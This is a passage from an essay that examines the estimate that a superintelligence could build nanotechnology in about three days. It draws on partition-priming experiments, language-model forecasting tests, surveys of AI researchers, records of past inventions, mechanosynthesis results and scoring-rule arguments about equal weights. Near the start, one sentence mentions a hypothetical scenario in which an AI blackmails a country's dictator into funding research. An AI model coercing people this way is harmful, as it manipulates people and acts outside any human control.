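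Kokotajlo is right that his formula can represent a smaller Earth. A forecaster persuaded by titotal can lower the number of orders of magnitude available from six to, say, two, which reduces the probability from 34% to 12%. But a forecaster who does this concedes much of the objection, because the galactic case doesn't help in choosing between two and six. "Research" also combines insight, experiments and computing power, which Kokotajlo himself distinguished, and he expected insight to come easily to a million superintelligences. They might have six extra orders of magnitude of thought and only two of experiments, and the probability would then depend on which one limits progress.

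Neither of them worked out a model of the case on Earth. titotal suggested a scenario in which an AI blackmails the dictator of a small country into starting a research programme. Kokotajlo liked the idea of a more earthly scenario but did not have the energy to pursue it. He guessed about 50% for the million superintelligences, but admitted he had more or less made that number up.

His formula does not produce the three-day estimate either. If 30 orders of magnitude are known to be enough, the median amount of research needed is almost ten orders more than humans have done. To get a median of three days, a forecaster would have to assume that superintelligences could do that research in three days.

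## Experiments and surveys on how the choice of categories shifts estimates

The seven-unit method of reaching the three-day estimate treats "seconds", "minutes" and "hours" as three separate possibilities. A forecaster who combined them into "under a day" would have five units, and the median would move from "days" to "weeks". Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that lists of alternatives also influence people who are not deliberately applying the principle of indifference, even when they know something about the subject.

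### Why a car fails to start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into categories, called branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people different versions of a tree for a car that fails to start. If the branch for ignition faults is deleted, for example, cars still have those faults, so the branch's probability should move to "all other problems". The researchers found that people were quite insensitive to what the tree left out, and that a branch seemed more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects.

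In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to the "all other" category. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which causes belong under which heading (ambiguity), or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

The last of these can be reasonable. If an experienced mechanic drew the tree, the absence of a branch is some evidence that the fault is rare. A list of time units provides no such evidence, because nobody chose seconds, minutes and hours with nanotechnology in mind. But the list does split fast outcomes into several categories, and splitting a car fault in the same way made it seem more important.

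### The hottest day of next week

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked two groups to judge the probability of the same event, changing only the wording of the question. One group estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two alternatives, Sunday hotter or not, and equal weights would give 1/2. The other group estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven alternatives and a probability of 1/7.

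The participants were students at American universities. In the study that included the Sunday question, 94 people answered three questions of this kind. Of those whose wording suggested a longer list, 49% gave exactly or almost exactly the equal-weights answer for that list, compared with 19% of those who saw the two-way wording.

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the second, seven-day wording simply makes people give lower numbers. They asked 42 people how likely it was that the hottest day would be a weekday, for which the seven-day division gives 5/7, or 71%, instead of 1/2. This time the seven-day wording produced higher answers, averaging 72% against 61% for the other wording.

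In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of these studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to one type of wording for every question.

| Event | Equal weights, two-way wording | Equal weights, longer list | Average answer, two-way wording | Average answer, longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 14% | 32% | 27% |
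| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% | 14% | 28% | 25% |
| IBM rises most among 30 stocks | 50% | 3% | 20% | 18% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% | 71% | 57% | 67% |
| An applicant gets a job | 50% | 10% | 60% | 48% |

Every average moved in the predicted direction, but mostly by less than in 2003. The lacrosse result passed one statistical test and failed another, and the IBM difference was small enough to be chance. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a replication database entry, lists it as mixed. Each participant answered all the questions, so earlier questions may have influenced later answers. Among participants who saw the IBM question first, the averages were further apart (22% and 14%), but only one of two tests supported the difference at the stricter threshold used for this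 follow-up.

The job question shows that the effect persists even when people have relevant information. Participants learned that a company would hire 10 of 100 applicants, and read part of a letter describing one of them as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The wording of the question still changed their average answer by 12 percentage points. In the original study, with 73 participants, the median was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the other.

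Even when the question about Sunday was worded as a choice between two options, 34% of the participants in 2024 answered within five points of 1/7, and only 19% answered within five points of 1/2. Most people know that a week has seven days and can divide it themselves. A development time has no such familiar division, so people estimating one may depend more on the categories they are given.

The experiments also do not establish which division is right. We can say that 5/7 is a better answer than 1/2 to the weekday question only because we know that weather hardly depends on the working week. We have no comparable knowledge to justify giving equal weights to hours, days and weeks in the development of nanotechnology.

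### How strong the pull towards equal weights is

Decision analysts often ask an expert for the probability of each event on a list, and they have a lot of freedom in writing that list. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that answers were biased towards equal probabilities for whatever events were on the list. They suggested that people typically start from equal weights and then adjust too little for what they know. They also argued that older explanations, such as availability and ambiguity, could not fully account for the effect.

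A simple formula expresses this idea. Let q be the probability that a person's evidence alone would support, e the equal-weights answer for the list they have in mind, and w the influence of equal weights, between 0 and 1. The probability they report is then

p = we + (1 − w)q.

If only the list changes, q stays the same and p changes by w times the change in e, so we can estimate w from Ding and Feldman's averages. For the Sunday question, the equal-weights answer changed by 36 points and the average by 5, so w is about 15%. For the other questions, w is about 47% (weekday), 31% (job) and 4% (IBM). These estimates are rough, and probably too low, because many participants ignored the division that the wording suggested.

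Suppose someone's evidence supports only a 1% chance that a superintelligence develops nanotechnology within a week, and w is 30%. If the alternatives are "within a week" and "later", the formula gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 1%, or about 16%. If they are the seven units from seconds to years, four of which fall within the first week, it gives about 18%. A list of ten periods with only one inside the first week would give less than 4%. The person could sincerely report any of these as their considered opinion, and a reader could not tell how much of the number came from evidence.

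People also seem to count possibilities when they learn something new. According to Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, they typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable events, cross out those that the new information rules out, and count the rest. Laplace reasoned this way about his three urns, and the method works if the original events were equally probable and the information only eliminates some of them. Fox and Levav found that irrelevant information, small changes in wording and the grouping of events all influenced people's answers. A forecaster who applied the method to the seven time units would cross out the first four after a week without success and give "weeks" a probability of 1/3, whether or not the week's work had gone well.

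The choice of categories can shift estimates even when people give a range instead of a single number. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes two studies in which people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. In principle they could have expressed their ignorance with a wide interval regardless of the categories listed, but their answers still depended on those categories. Replacing one probability distribution with a set of them, as Benétreau-Dupin recommends for cases of ignorance, therefore does not guarantee that the categories won't influence which set people choose.

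### Experiments and markets with money at stake

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether wording affected people's choices when money was at stake, since people might then judge more carefully. They offered 144 people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular stock rose more that day than the other 29 in the Dow Jones index, and paid some randomly selected participants according to their choices. The bet is worth $25 on average if the probability of winning is 1/2, but only $1.67 if it is 1/30. The bet was chosen by 23% of those who saw wording that suggested two alternatives and 11% of those who saw wording that suggested 30.

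This is the weakest of the 2003 results, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the wording had no effect. Ding and Feldman found no sign of the effect. In their replication, 21% took the bet with the two-way wording and 24% with the other. But their participants received a fixed payment whatever they chose, so the replication does not establish how people behave when money depends on their choice.

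Markets are a harder test because traders who notice that a list of categories has pushed some prices too high can profit by betting against them, and enough such traders should remove the error. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) looked for the bias in laboratory experiments, prediction markets for economic statistics and horse racing, and found that it affected market prices too. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the participants included experienced traders at major financial institutions, and the racing data covered nine years.

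In the markets for economic statistics, people traded on what an official figure would be. If the possible values are divided into N ranges, the bias pushes the price of each range towards 1/N. Dividing part of the scale into more ranges should therefore raise the total price of that part.

The racing data covered 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001, according to *Business Briefings*, a blog's account of the study from 2013. Bettors overrated long shots when the field was small. Equal weights would give each horse a 20% chance in a field of five and a 9% chance in a field of 11. If a horse's true chance was 5%, a bettor who put 10% weight on those figures and 90% on the true chance would estimate 6.5% in the smaller field and 5.4% in the larger one. According to the blog, the finding arises because a horse's chance does not depend on the number of its rivals. This cannot be right in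 general, because each extra rival is another horse that might win. A fair comparison needs long shots that win equally often in small and large fields.

Sonnemann and colleagues accepted that another theory might explain any one of their four studies, but argued that no single alternative could explain them all. Their work suggests that neither experience nor money reliably removes the bias. Both should help more when results arrive quickly, as in racing, than in forecasts of nanotechnology, where nobody has ever been paid for a correct bet.

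### Language models as forecasters

Researchers also use large language models to make forecasts, and have tested whether those forecasts are consistent with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) proposed conditions that any set of probabilities should meet. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. People violated the second condition when Fox and Rottenstreich asked them about Sunday.

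Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models about groups of related future events, sometimes in separate chats and sometimes in a single one. They looked for answers that would allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a forecaster who gives 60% to "nanotechnology within a year" and 50% to "later or never" should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together always pay $1.

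In their wider tests, Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes's theorem when they updated on new evidence, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) attributes inconsistent forecasts partly to the usual practice of asking about each event separately, so the model can't compare its answers. Asking about related events together can reveal a contradiction, but correcting it mechanically may make the better forecast worse.

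The format of a question also affects language models' estimates. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared asking models for several candidate estimates with asking for several estimates and a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error on problems with a known answer by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights to average the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so nearly all of the increase came from the different numbers the models produced when asked for weights. In another experiment, Jhang asked for the probabilities of three exhaustive options together instead of separately and rescaled them to add to 100%. This improved one measure of error, but Jhang could not confirm a gain in accuracy.

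These tests detect many kinds of contradiction, so a failure does not by itself show a bias towards 1/N. A model that passes them could still be using a poor scale, since the uniform, log-uniform and speed-based forecasts for nanotechnology conflict with one another but are each consistent with the laws of probability.

### Asking AI researchers for dates

Researchers who survey people about technical timelines have to choose which event to ask about and what form the answer should take. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, randomly varies both.

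Some participants name the number of years until an event has a given probability, such as 50%. Others give the probability that it will happen within a given number of years. The second format tends to produce later forecasts. In the 2016 survey, researchers who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a median answer of 40 years. Those who were asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%.

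A pull towards equal weights cannot explain this gap. The question "will it happen within 40 years?" has two alternatives, so the pull should have moved answers towards 50% and made the two groups agree. Perhaps people imagine how the event comes about when asked for a date, but remember that it might not happen when asked for a probability. Whatever the cause, the form of the answer can shift a forecast even when the list of alternatives stays the same.

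The choice of event made a larger difference. The 2023 survey's median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Researchers asked about occupations considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before estimating a date for full automation, which may have made the obstacles easier to picture. The 69-year gap is evidence that at least one of the forecasts is badly wrong, but we can't tell which from the survey.

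The same choices would arise in a survey about nanotechnology. Asking "When will a superintelligence have a 50% chance of success?" might give an earlier median than asking "What is the chance of success within a year?", and breaking the project into design, manufacture and testing might give a later median than asking about it as a whole.

### The categories of a prediction market

In the Manifold market on the first molecular assembler, six of the nine answers cover the first year after superintelligence, two cover everything later, and the last is "Other". Equal weights would put 67% on the first year. If the answers had instead been "within a year", "1 to 10 years", "10 to 100 years", "more than 100 years" and "never", equal weights would put 20% on the first year. With values of w between 4% and 47%, as in Ding and Feldman's experiment, this change would move the average answer by 2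 to 22 percentage points.

The answers also differ greatly in width on a logarithmic scale. "Less than one day" runs from a second to 23 hours, while "181 to 365 days" covers only a factor of two. Traders put 2% on the first and 51% on the second, so they were not simply spreading probability evenly over either the logarithmic scale or the listed answers. But with so little trading, one trader could have produced the 51%. Four of the nine answers stood at exactly 1.5%, perhaps only because hardly anyone had traded them.

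One of those four was "Other", which is the correct answer if a molecular assembler is physically impossible or if someone builds one before superintelligence arrives. Its price of 1.5% is hard to reconcile with doubts like titotal's about Drexler's version of the technology. People who judged fault trees also gave too little probability to the catch-all branch, but this market is so small that the low price could just as easily come from a lack of trading.

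## What the record of past inventions and physical delays adds

People know something about how long inventions take and how long laboratories, couriers and factories take to do their part. Giving equal weights to a minute and a decade ignores this knowledge, as if there were no reason to favor either. The knowledge applies imperfectly to a superintelligence, since nobody has watched one work, but it is relevant to the lower limit of the forecast, which largely determines the three-day median.

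### Fast projects and slow inventions

*Contra EY*, the 2022 essay behind the 30-year figure, compares two groups of human projects. The first group comes from a list of ambitious projects completed quickly. Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Lockheed designed and built the P-80, an early American jet fighter, in 143 days. The first iPod took 290 days and the first nuclear submarine took 1,173. All of these teams relied on decades of earlier work.

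The second group consists of technologies that had little to build on. The essay puts nanotechnology in this group and predicts at least 30 years of effort before an AI could manage without people in its supply chain.

The dates in the second group matter most, and some of them depend heavily on where one starts and stops the clock.

| Technology | Interval in *Contra EY* | What the interval covers | A narrower interval |
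|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 27 years | the Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 4 years to the first flight |
| Submarine | 63 years | the *Nautilus* of 1800 to one that could sink a warship | n/a |
| Atomic bomb | 40 years | Einstein's theory of relativity to Hiroshima | under 7 years from the discovery of nuclear fission |
| mRNA vaccine | 36 years | first laboratory synthesis to mass production | n/a |
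| LED lighting | at least 30 years | experimental device to commercial lighting | n/a |
| Digital photography | about 30 years | development to beating film on cost and quality | n/a |

The figure for aeroplanes is too long even by the measure it uses. Factories built well over 100,000 aircraft during the First World War, so mass production began less than 20 years after the Wrights started. The figure for the atomic bomb counts from 1905, when no physicist had a reason to attempt one. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the bomb fell on Hiroshima six years and eight months later.

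One reader of the essay objected that the years should be counted from when people begin working on a problem in earnest. Submarines took 63 years partly because hardly anyone was pressing to improve them. Some other inventions also had very few people working on them, and some had to wait for better materials. Elapsed years therefore overstate the effort an invention needed. Most of the intervals also end at a later stage than the three-day estimate, because they run until a product was cheap or widespread, whereas the estimate stops at the first working machine.

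These corrections shorten the timelines in the record, but accounting for failures lengthens them, because both groups contain only successes. People had tried to fly for centuries before the Wrights, and many other ideas from the same period never worked. Davidson's list of ambitious technologies, which also contained only successes, had a median of 75 years.

The fast group may be the better guide to a superintelligence that could do most of the science by thought alone, because those projects show how long building takes when the builders already know roughly what to build. With Moderna's 45 days as the lower limit and 30 years still the upper one, equal weights on the logarithmic scale would give a median of 1.9 years. That lower limit is probably too cautious, since a superintelligence might do better than one company did. But it would have to do very much better to get back to three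 days, and with a machine far less familiar than a vaccine.

### Delays that thought cannot shorten

Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The first batch took 45 days, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months after the sequence appeared. Most of those months went on trials. The vaccine needs two doses 28 days apart, so no trial of the full course could have taken less than four weeks, however fast the people running it could think.

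Lockheed finished the P-80's airframe in 143 days, but the engine broke during ground tests and a replacement had to come from Britain. The aircraft first flew almost two months after the airframe was finished.

Engineers call a chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it a serial chain. If the steps have unavoidable delays d₁, d₂, …, dₖ, the total time T satisfies

T ≥ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ.

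Extra workers and faster thinking can shorten other parts of the project, but the total time cannot fall below this sum. If some steps can run side by side, only the slowest of them counts toward the sum.

*Contra EY* quotes an engineer who applies this reasoning to factories. No factory runs entirely without people, and even a highly automated one needs physical changes before it can make different products. A chip factory takes about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. The engineer could easily imagine a superintelligence cutting this to ten weeks, or perhaps to one, by designing and installing faster machines, but somebody would have to build those machines first. Buying the factory, or persuading its owners to cooperate, would not remove the wait.

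The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI emails companies to order its first molecules and someone mixes them. If an order takes two days to make and deliver, an AI that gets everything right on the first attempt has one day left to meet the three-day estimate. If it needs to see the results before placing a second order, the two orders alone take four days.

A delay matters to a forecast only if the project needs the step that causes it. Another objection to the essay was that the first machine might not need a factory, since some experiments fit in a home workshop and others cost as much as a particle accelerator. In that case, an argument about chip production would be irrelevant, although the couriers would still take a day or two. To know which delays apply, a forecaster has to look at attempts to build nanotechnology itself.

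### Attempts to build atom by atom

In 2023, the critic titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had founded in 2001 to pursue Drexler's idea using diamond and similar materials. Their method was mechanosynthesis, in which a tool holds a reactive group of atoms and presses it into place. Mechanical force therefore controls the reaction, whereas molecules in an ordinary reaction meet at random.

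Almost all of the project's output was theoretical. One paper calculated whether a tool could place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then let go. A tool this small has to form a chemical bond with the atoms to hold them and break it to release them. In the calculation, lowering the pair onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away required about 5, and it took less energy for the carbon to come away with the tool than to stay behind. In simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon-tipped one failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, a result titotal found hard to believe.

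The project had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, which began experiments in October 2008. After ten months it had only a few poor images of a diamond surface. The microscope's tip tended to lose its atomic shape. On silicon, researchers can restore the tip by pressing it into the surface, but on diamond they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. The team switched to silicon. Without clear images of the diamond, nobody could have told whether a carbon pair had landed in the right place, so the calculations about tools were of little practical use. A theorist would have struggled to foresee this obstacle.

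titotal concluded that nanofactories of this kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Advanced AI would speed things up, but experiments would limit how much. Accurate simulations could take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. If an AI hired people to do this, the work would go at a human pace, and an automated laboratory would itself probably take people years to build.

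Part of the review is now out of date. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface. The team works for CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, and includes Freitas and Merkle. They arranged nine pairs in an X and attached new pairs to ones already in place, making chains of four carbon atoms. The four steps needed to build two such chains side by side succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts.

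This is real progress on what titotal had called the first step, but it is still far from a machine that can copy itself. The company worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero, on silicon instead of diamond, and reported the results itself. Each molecular tool delivered one pair, and the team moved closer in tiny increments, taking an image after each. Across all four steps, 327 of 351 attempts (93%) succeeded. At that rate, a structure needing 100 placements in a row would come out perfect about once in 1,200 tries, unless its builders could correct mistakes along the way.

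Roughly 18 years separate Moriarty's first experiments from these short carbon chains. Few people were working in the area for most of that time, so the delay is a poor measure of how hard the problem is, but it gives no sign that a clever design was all that was missing.

### Whether a superintelligence could do with fewer experiments

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, another essay on LessWrong, explains why the experiments would be hard to skip. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already studied every chip on it in isolation. Nanomachines have no comparable catalogue of well-studied parts. Physicists know the relevant laws very well, but in practice they can't compute the behaviour of a large system from those laws, so they use approximations and check them against experiments.

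Yudkowsky replied that the same style of argument would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, and some did tell him so. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system well short of superintelligence, made accurate predictions for a great many proteins. He added that a designer has an easier task than a biologist, because the designer can choose proteins whose folding is easy to predict.

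The example shows that confident claims about what computers cannot predict have a poor record. It is weaker evidence that a superintelligence could do without experiments, because AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over roughly 50 years. Nobody has a comparable collection for molecular machines. Cowie and colleagues' simulations agreed well with their microscope images, which is encouraging. But they used the simulations to identify structures they had imaged, which is easier than designing a whole machine without images.

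Other replies to the essay argued that human research is the wrong standard. People make frequent errors in long chains of reasoning, so they have to keep checking their ideas against the world. A mind that made far fewer errors could go further between checks. It could also choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, as engineers do when they make a bridge stronger than their calculations require.

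A superintelligence could also run many experiments at once. How much time this saves depends on how many rounds are needed, where each round uses the results of the one before. Suppose there are M candidate designs, and each round compares m groups of them and keeps the best group. The number of rounds needed to find one design is

r = log M / log m.

With a trillion candidates, comparing ten groups at a time takes 12 rounds. Comparing 1,000 at a time takes four, and a million at a time takes two. If better simulation first cut the trillion candidates to a million, comparing 1,000 groups at a time would take only two rounds. Both replies therefore have merit, and together they could eliminate most of the rounds. But at least one round would still be needed, and if a round takes a week, even one is too slow for the three-day estimate.

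When Kokotajlo argued with titotal about a million superintelligences, he thought a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or a couple of years at most. He expected people to do only the manual work, so the research would not slow to a human pace, but he did not claim anything as fast as three days. Even someone who finds titotal far too pessimistic may therefore expect the work to take months.

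### Estimating the steps separately

Epoch AI proposes specifying the technology and the AI before estimating durations. This extends exploratory engineering, which looks for a detailed, physically plausible route to a future technology. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. His calculation showed that spaceflight was possible but not when it would happen, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI concedes that it picked successful examples.

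Critics say that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests first imagining something easier, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too. If not, the exercise would at least show which further ability the smarter AIs would need.

A small example shows how this changes a forecast. The durations in it are invented. Suppose a superintelligence has money, an internet connection and willing human staff, and that its thinking takes no time at all. It must wait w days for equipment, then carry out n rounds of experiments that take d days each, so the total time is

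T = w + n × d.

Suppose the wait w is 14 days, the number of rounds n is between 1 and 100, and the length of each round d is between 1 and 9 days, with n and d independent and log-uniform. The median of n is 10 rounds and the median of d is 3 days. Because both distributions are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the median of their product is the product of their medians, 30 days. Adding the wait gives a median total of 44 days.

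| Assumption | Wait for equipment | Rounds | Time per round | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 14 days | 1 to 100 | 1 to 9 days | 44 days |
| The laboratory is already equipped | none | 1 to 100 | 1 to 9 days | 30 days |
| Better simulation | 14 days | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 days | 23 days |
| Faster experiments | 14 days | 1 to 100 | 1 to 9 hours | 15 days |
| All three improvements | none | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 hours | 9 hours |
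| Someone must build a new laboratory | 1 year | 1 to 100 | 1 to 9 days | 13 months |

The medians run from nine hours to 13 months, so the decomposition does not rule out three days. Its advantage is that two people who disagree can find out why. One may think an experiment takes hours and the other that it takes a week, and they could settle this by asking a laboratory, which could not have told them whether a minute deserves as much weight as a month. The example still uses equal weights for rounds and days, but over ranges narrow enough for the endpoints to be meaningful.

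The starting case also assumes that every step is possible. Suppose instead that the project depends on three things, such as a tool that releases its atoms, a way to correct errors and a machine that can copy itself, and that each has an independent 20% chance of being impossible. The probability that all three are possible is 0.8³, or 51%, and the median rises from 44 days to about 15 months. Multiplying the probabilities is right only if the project has no other route. If diamond proves unworkable, another material may do, and titotal noted that the number of other materials is enormous.

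### Forecasts of nanotechnology since 1986

People have been predicting the arrival of nanotechnology for 40 years, and enough of their deadlines have passed to check the predictions. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), a blog post about the prediction in *Engines of Creation*, reports that Drexler expected molecular assemblers within 30 years of 1986. Creative Loafing (2002), an American newspaper, reported that he had predicted large-scale applications by 2007. He was more guarded in his actual testimony to a Senate hearing in 1992, saying that he could calculate how molecular machines behave but not how fast a research programme would progress, and that 15 years "would not be surprising".

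In a 1993 magazine feature, now in Elon University's collection of old predictions, Drexler wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to devices of molecular size around 2015. Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. IEET's *Predicting the Future* repeats a projection by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, that molecular manufacturing was "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020".

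| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected development | Expected date | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | molecular assemblers | by 2016 | not achieved |
| Drexler | 1992 | large-scale applications | 2007 "would not be surprising" | not achieved |
| Drexler | 1993 | computing devices of molecular size | around 2015 | not achieved |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | molecular nanotechnology | by 2010 | not achieved |
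| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2006 | molecular manufacturing | almost certainly by 2020 | not achieved |

The Nanofactory Collaboration planned for commercial nanofactories by 2030. That date has not yet passed, but the project's website now describes its goal in the past tense.

The five failures are not independent, since Yudkowsky started from a date Drexler had given and moved it earlier, and the advocacy group worked within Drexler's vision. Still, every error was in the same direction. *My Critique Of Drexler*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, may help explain the pattern. Hanson admired Drexler's command of science and engineering and doubted that much of it was very wrong, but found his reasoning about society much weaker. How soon a technology arrives depends on funding and institutions as well as physics.

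According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler had assumed that some government could still run a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, but none tried. A wait of perhaps 10 to 20 years and the difficulty of keeping the profits deterred investors, and universities showed little interest. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that the subject received little explicit attention in academia, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active. The missed dates are therefore better evidence of how much effort people would make than of how much the technology needs.

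All of these forecasts concerned human research, so they affect the three-day estimate mainly through its upper limit of 30 years. Raising that limit to titotal's minimum of 60 years would increase the log-uniform median only from 2.8 days to 3.9. A single two-week wait for equipment would raise the median much more.

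## When equal weights are an acceptable basis for a forecast

One defence of the principle of indifference is that spreading probability evenly over a fixed list of alternatives limits how badly a forecast can turn out, whichever alternative is true. Another applies when the reasons on each side are symmetrical. Both defences suit some everyday forecasts much better than they suit a forecast of nanotechnology.

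### The best worst case

Equal weights have the best worst-case score under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true alternative, so that higher scores are better. If exactly one of n alternatives is true, equal weights score log(1/n) whichever one it is. Unequal weights must give at least one alternative a probability below 1/n, because the probabilities add up to 1, and if that alternative is true, the score is below log(1/n).

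The Brier rule gives a penalty instead. It adds up the squared differences between the forecaster's probabilities and the truth, counting the true alternative as 1 and the others as 0. If alternative k is true, the penalty is

(1 − pₖ)² + (the sum of the other pᵢ²) = 1 − 2pₖ + Σ pᵢ².

With equal weights, the squared probabilities sum to 1/n, so the penalty is 1 − 2/n + 1/n = 1 − 1/n. Any other weights have a sum of squares above 1/n and a smallest probability below 1/n. If the least probable alternative is true, their penalty exceeds 1 − 1/n, so equal weights again give the smallest worst-case penalty.

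The table compares equal weights on three alternatives with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, using natural logarithms.

| True alternative | Log score, equal weights | Log score, 60/30/10 | Brier penalty, equal weights | Brier penalty, 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.10 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Second | −1.10 | −1.20 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Third | −1.10 | −2.30 | 0.67 | 1.26 |

Both rules ignore the order of the alternatives. If nanotechnology takes weeks, a forecaster gets no more credit for putting probability on "months" than on "seconds". Weather forecasters often use a rule that rewards near misses, the ranked probability score. For the seven time units, it applies the squared penalty to six yes-or-no questions, from "seconds?" and "minutes or less?" up to "months or less?". The most cautious forecast gives each question a 50% chance of yes, because any other forecast does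 worse in at least one of two cases, when the answer is "seconds" or when it is "years".

Putting half the probability on "seconds", half on "years" and nothing in between gives a penalty of 1.5 whatever happens, while equal weights can lead to a penalty of 1.86. Equal weights are therefore the cautious choice only if the forecaster considers all mistakes equally bad, which is an odd view when forecasting a duration.

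### Pettigrew's argument from accuracy

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, treats choosing credences like any other choice. His argument for the principle of indifference has three steps:

- The value of a set of credences is its accuracy, which we measure by its squared distance from the perfect credences, 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood.
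- Someone without evidence should choose the option whose worst outcome is best, a rule called Maximin.
- Equal credences have the best worst outcome.

The third step is the mathematical result for the Brier rule, so the controversial step is the second. Pettigrew described it as "an extreme sort of risk aversion" and noted that anyone who follows it would refuse a bet that pays £1 billion if the sun rises tomorrow and costs £1 if it doesn't. *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017) objects that he treated this caution as "normative bedrock" without arguing for it.

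Pettigrew later changed his mind. In a draft of *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021), he calls Maximin "an excess of caution" that nobody is obliged to show. Suppose one option is worth either 1 or slightly more, and another is worth either slightly less than 1 or 1,000. Maximin requires the first option, although choosing the second seems at least reasonable.

Milder caution can also lead to equal weights. Suppose someone judges each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with weight λ on the best. Pettigrew shows that equal credences are still the right choice if λ is at most 1/n, where n is the number of alternatives. If λ is larger, the person should give a credence of λ to any one alternative and divide the rest equally among the others.

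The argument therefore supports equal credences over a longer list only for a more cautious person. With three alternatives, someone who puts a weight of 1/4 on the best outcome should have equal credences. With the seven time units, the same person should give 25% to one unit and 12.5% to each of the others. Their median for nanotechnology is then one day if they favour "seconds" and seven days if they favour "years". Pettigrew would count both forecasts as rational.

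Neither the scoring results nor Pettigrew's argument settles which alternatives belong on the list. In Pettigrew's example, his six-year-old godson knew only the names of the three candidates in the 2020 American presidential election. The boy could give each candidate a probability of 1/3, or give "Joe wins" 1/2 and divide the rest equally between Donald and Jo. In 2016 Pettigrew argued that people should use the finest division their concepts allow, but he has since rejected that argument.

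In *Learning is a Risky Business*, the philosopher Wayne Myrvold (2017) also objected that Pettigrew's formulation of the principle prevents people from learning from experience. For example, ten attempts at a laboratory procedure can produce 1,024 sequences of success and failure. If all are equally probable, then after nine successes in a row the chance of a tenth is still 1/2, because the two remaining sequences are equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession, which instead gives equal weight to the possible success rates, puts the chance at 10/11. Pettigrew (2022) replies that priors that weight every sequence equally are permissible, even if we dislike the results, but that his new account no longer requires them.

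### Reasons that balance and reasons that conflict

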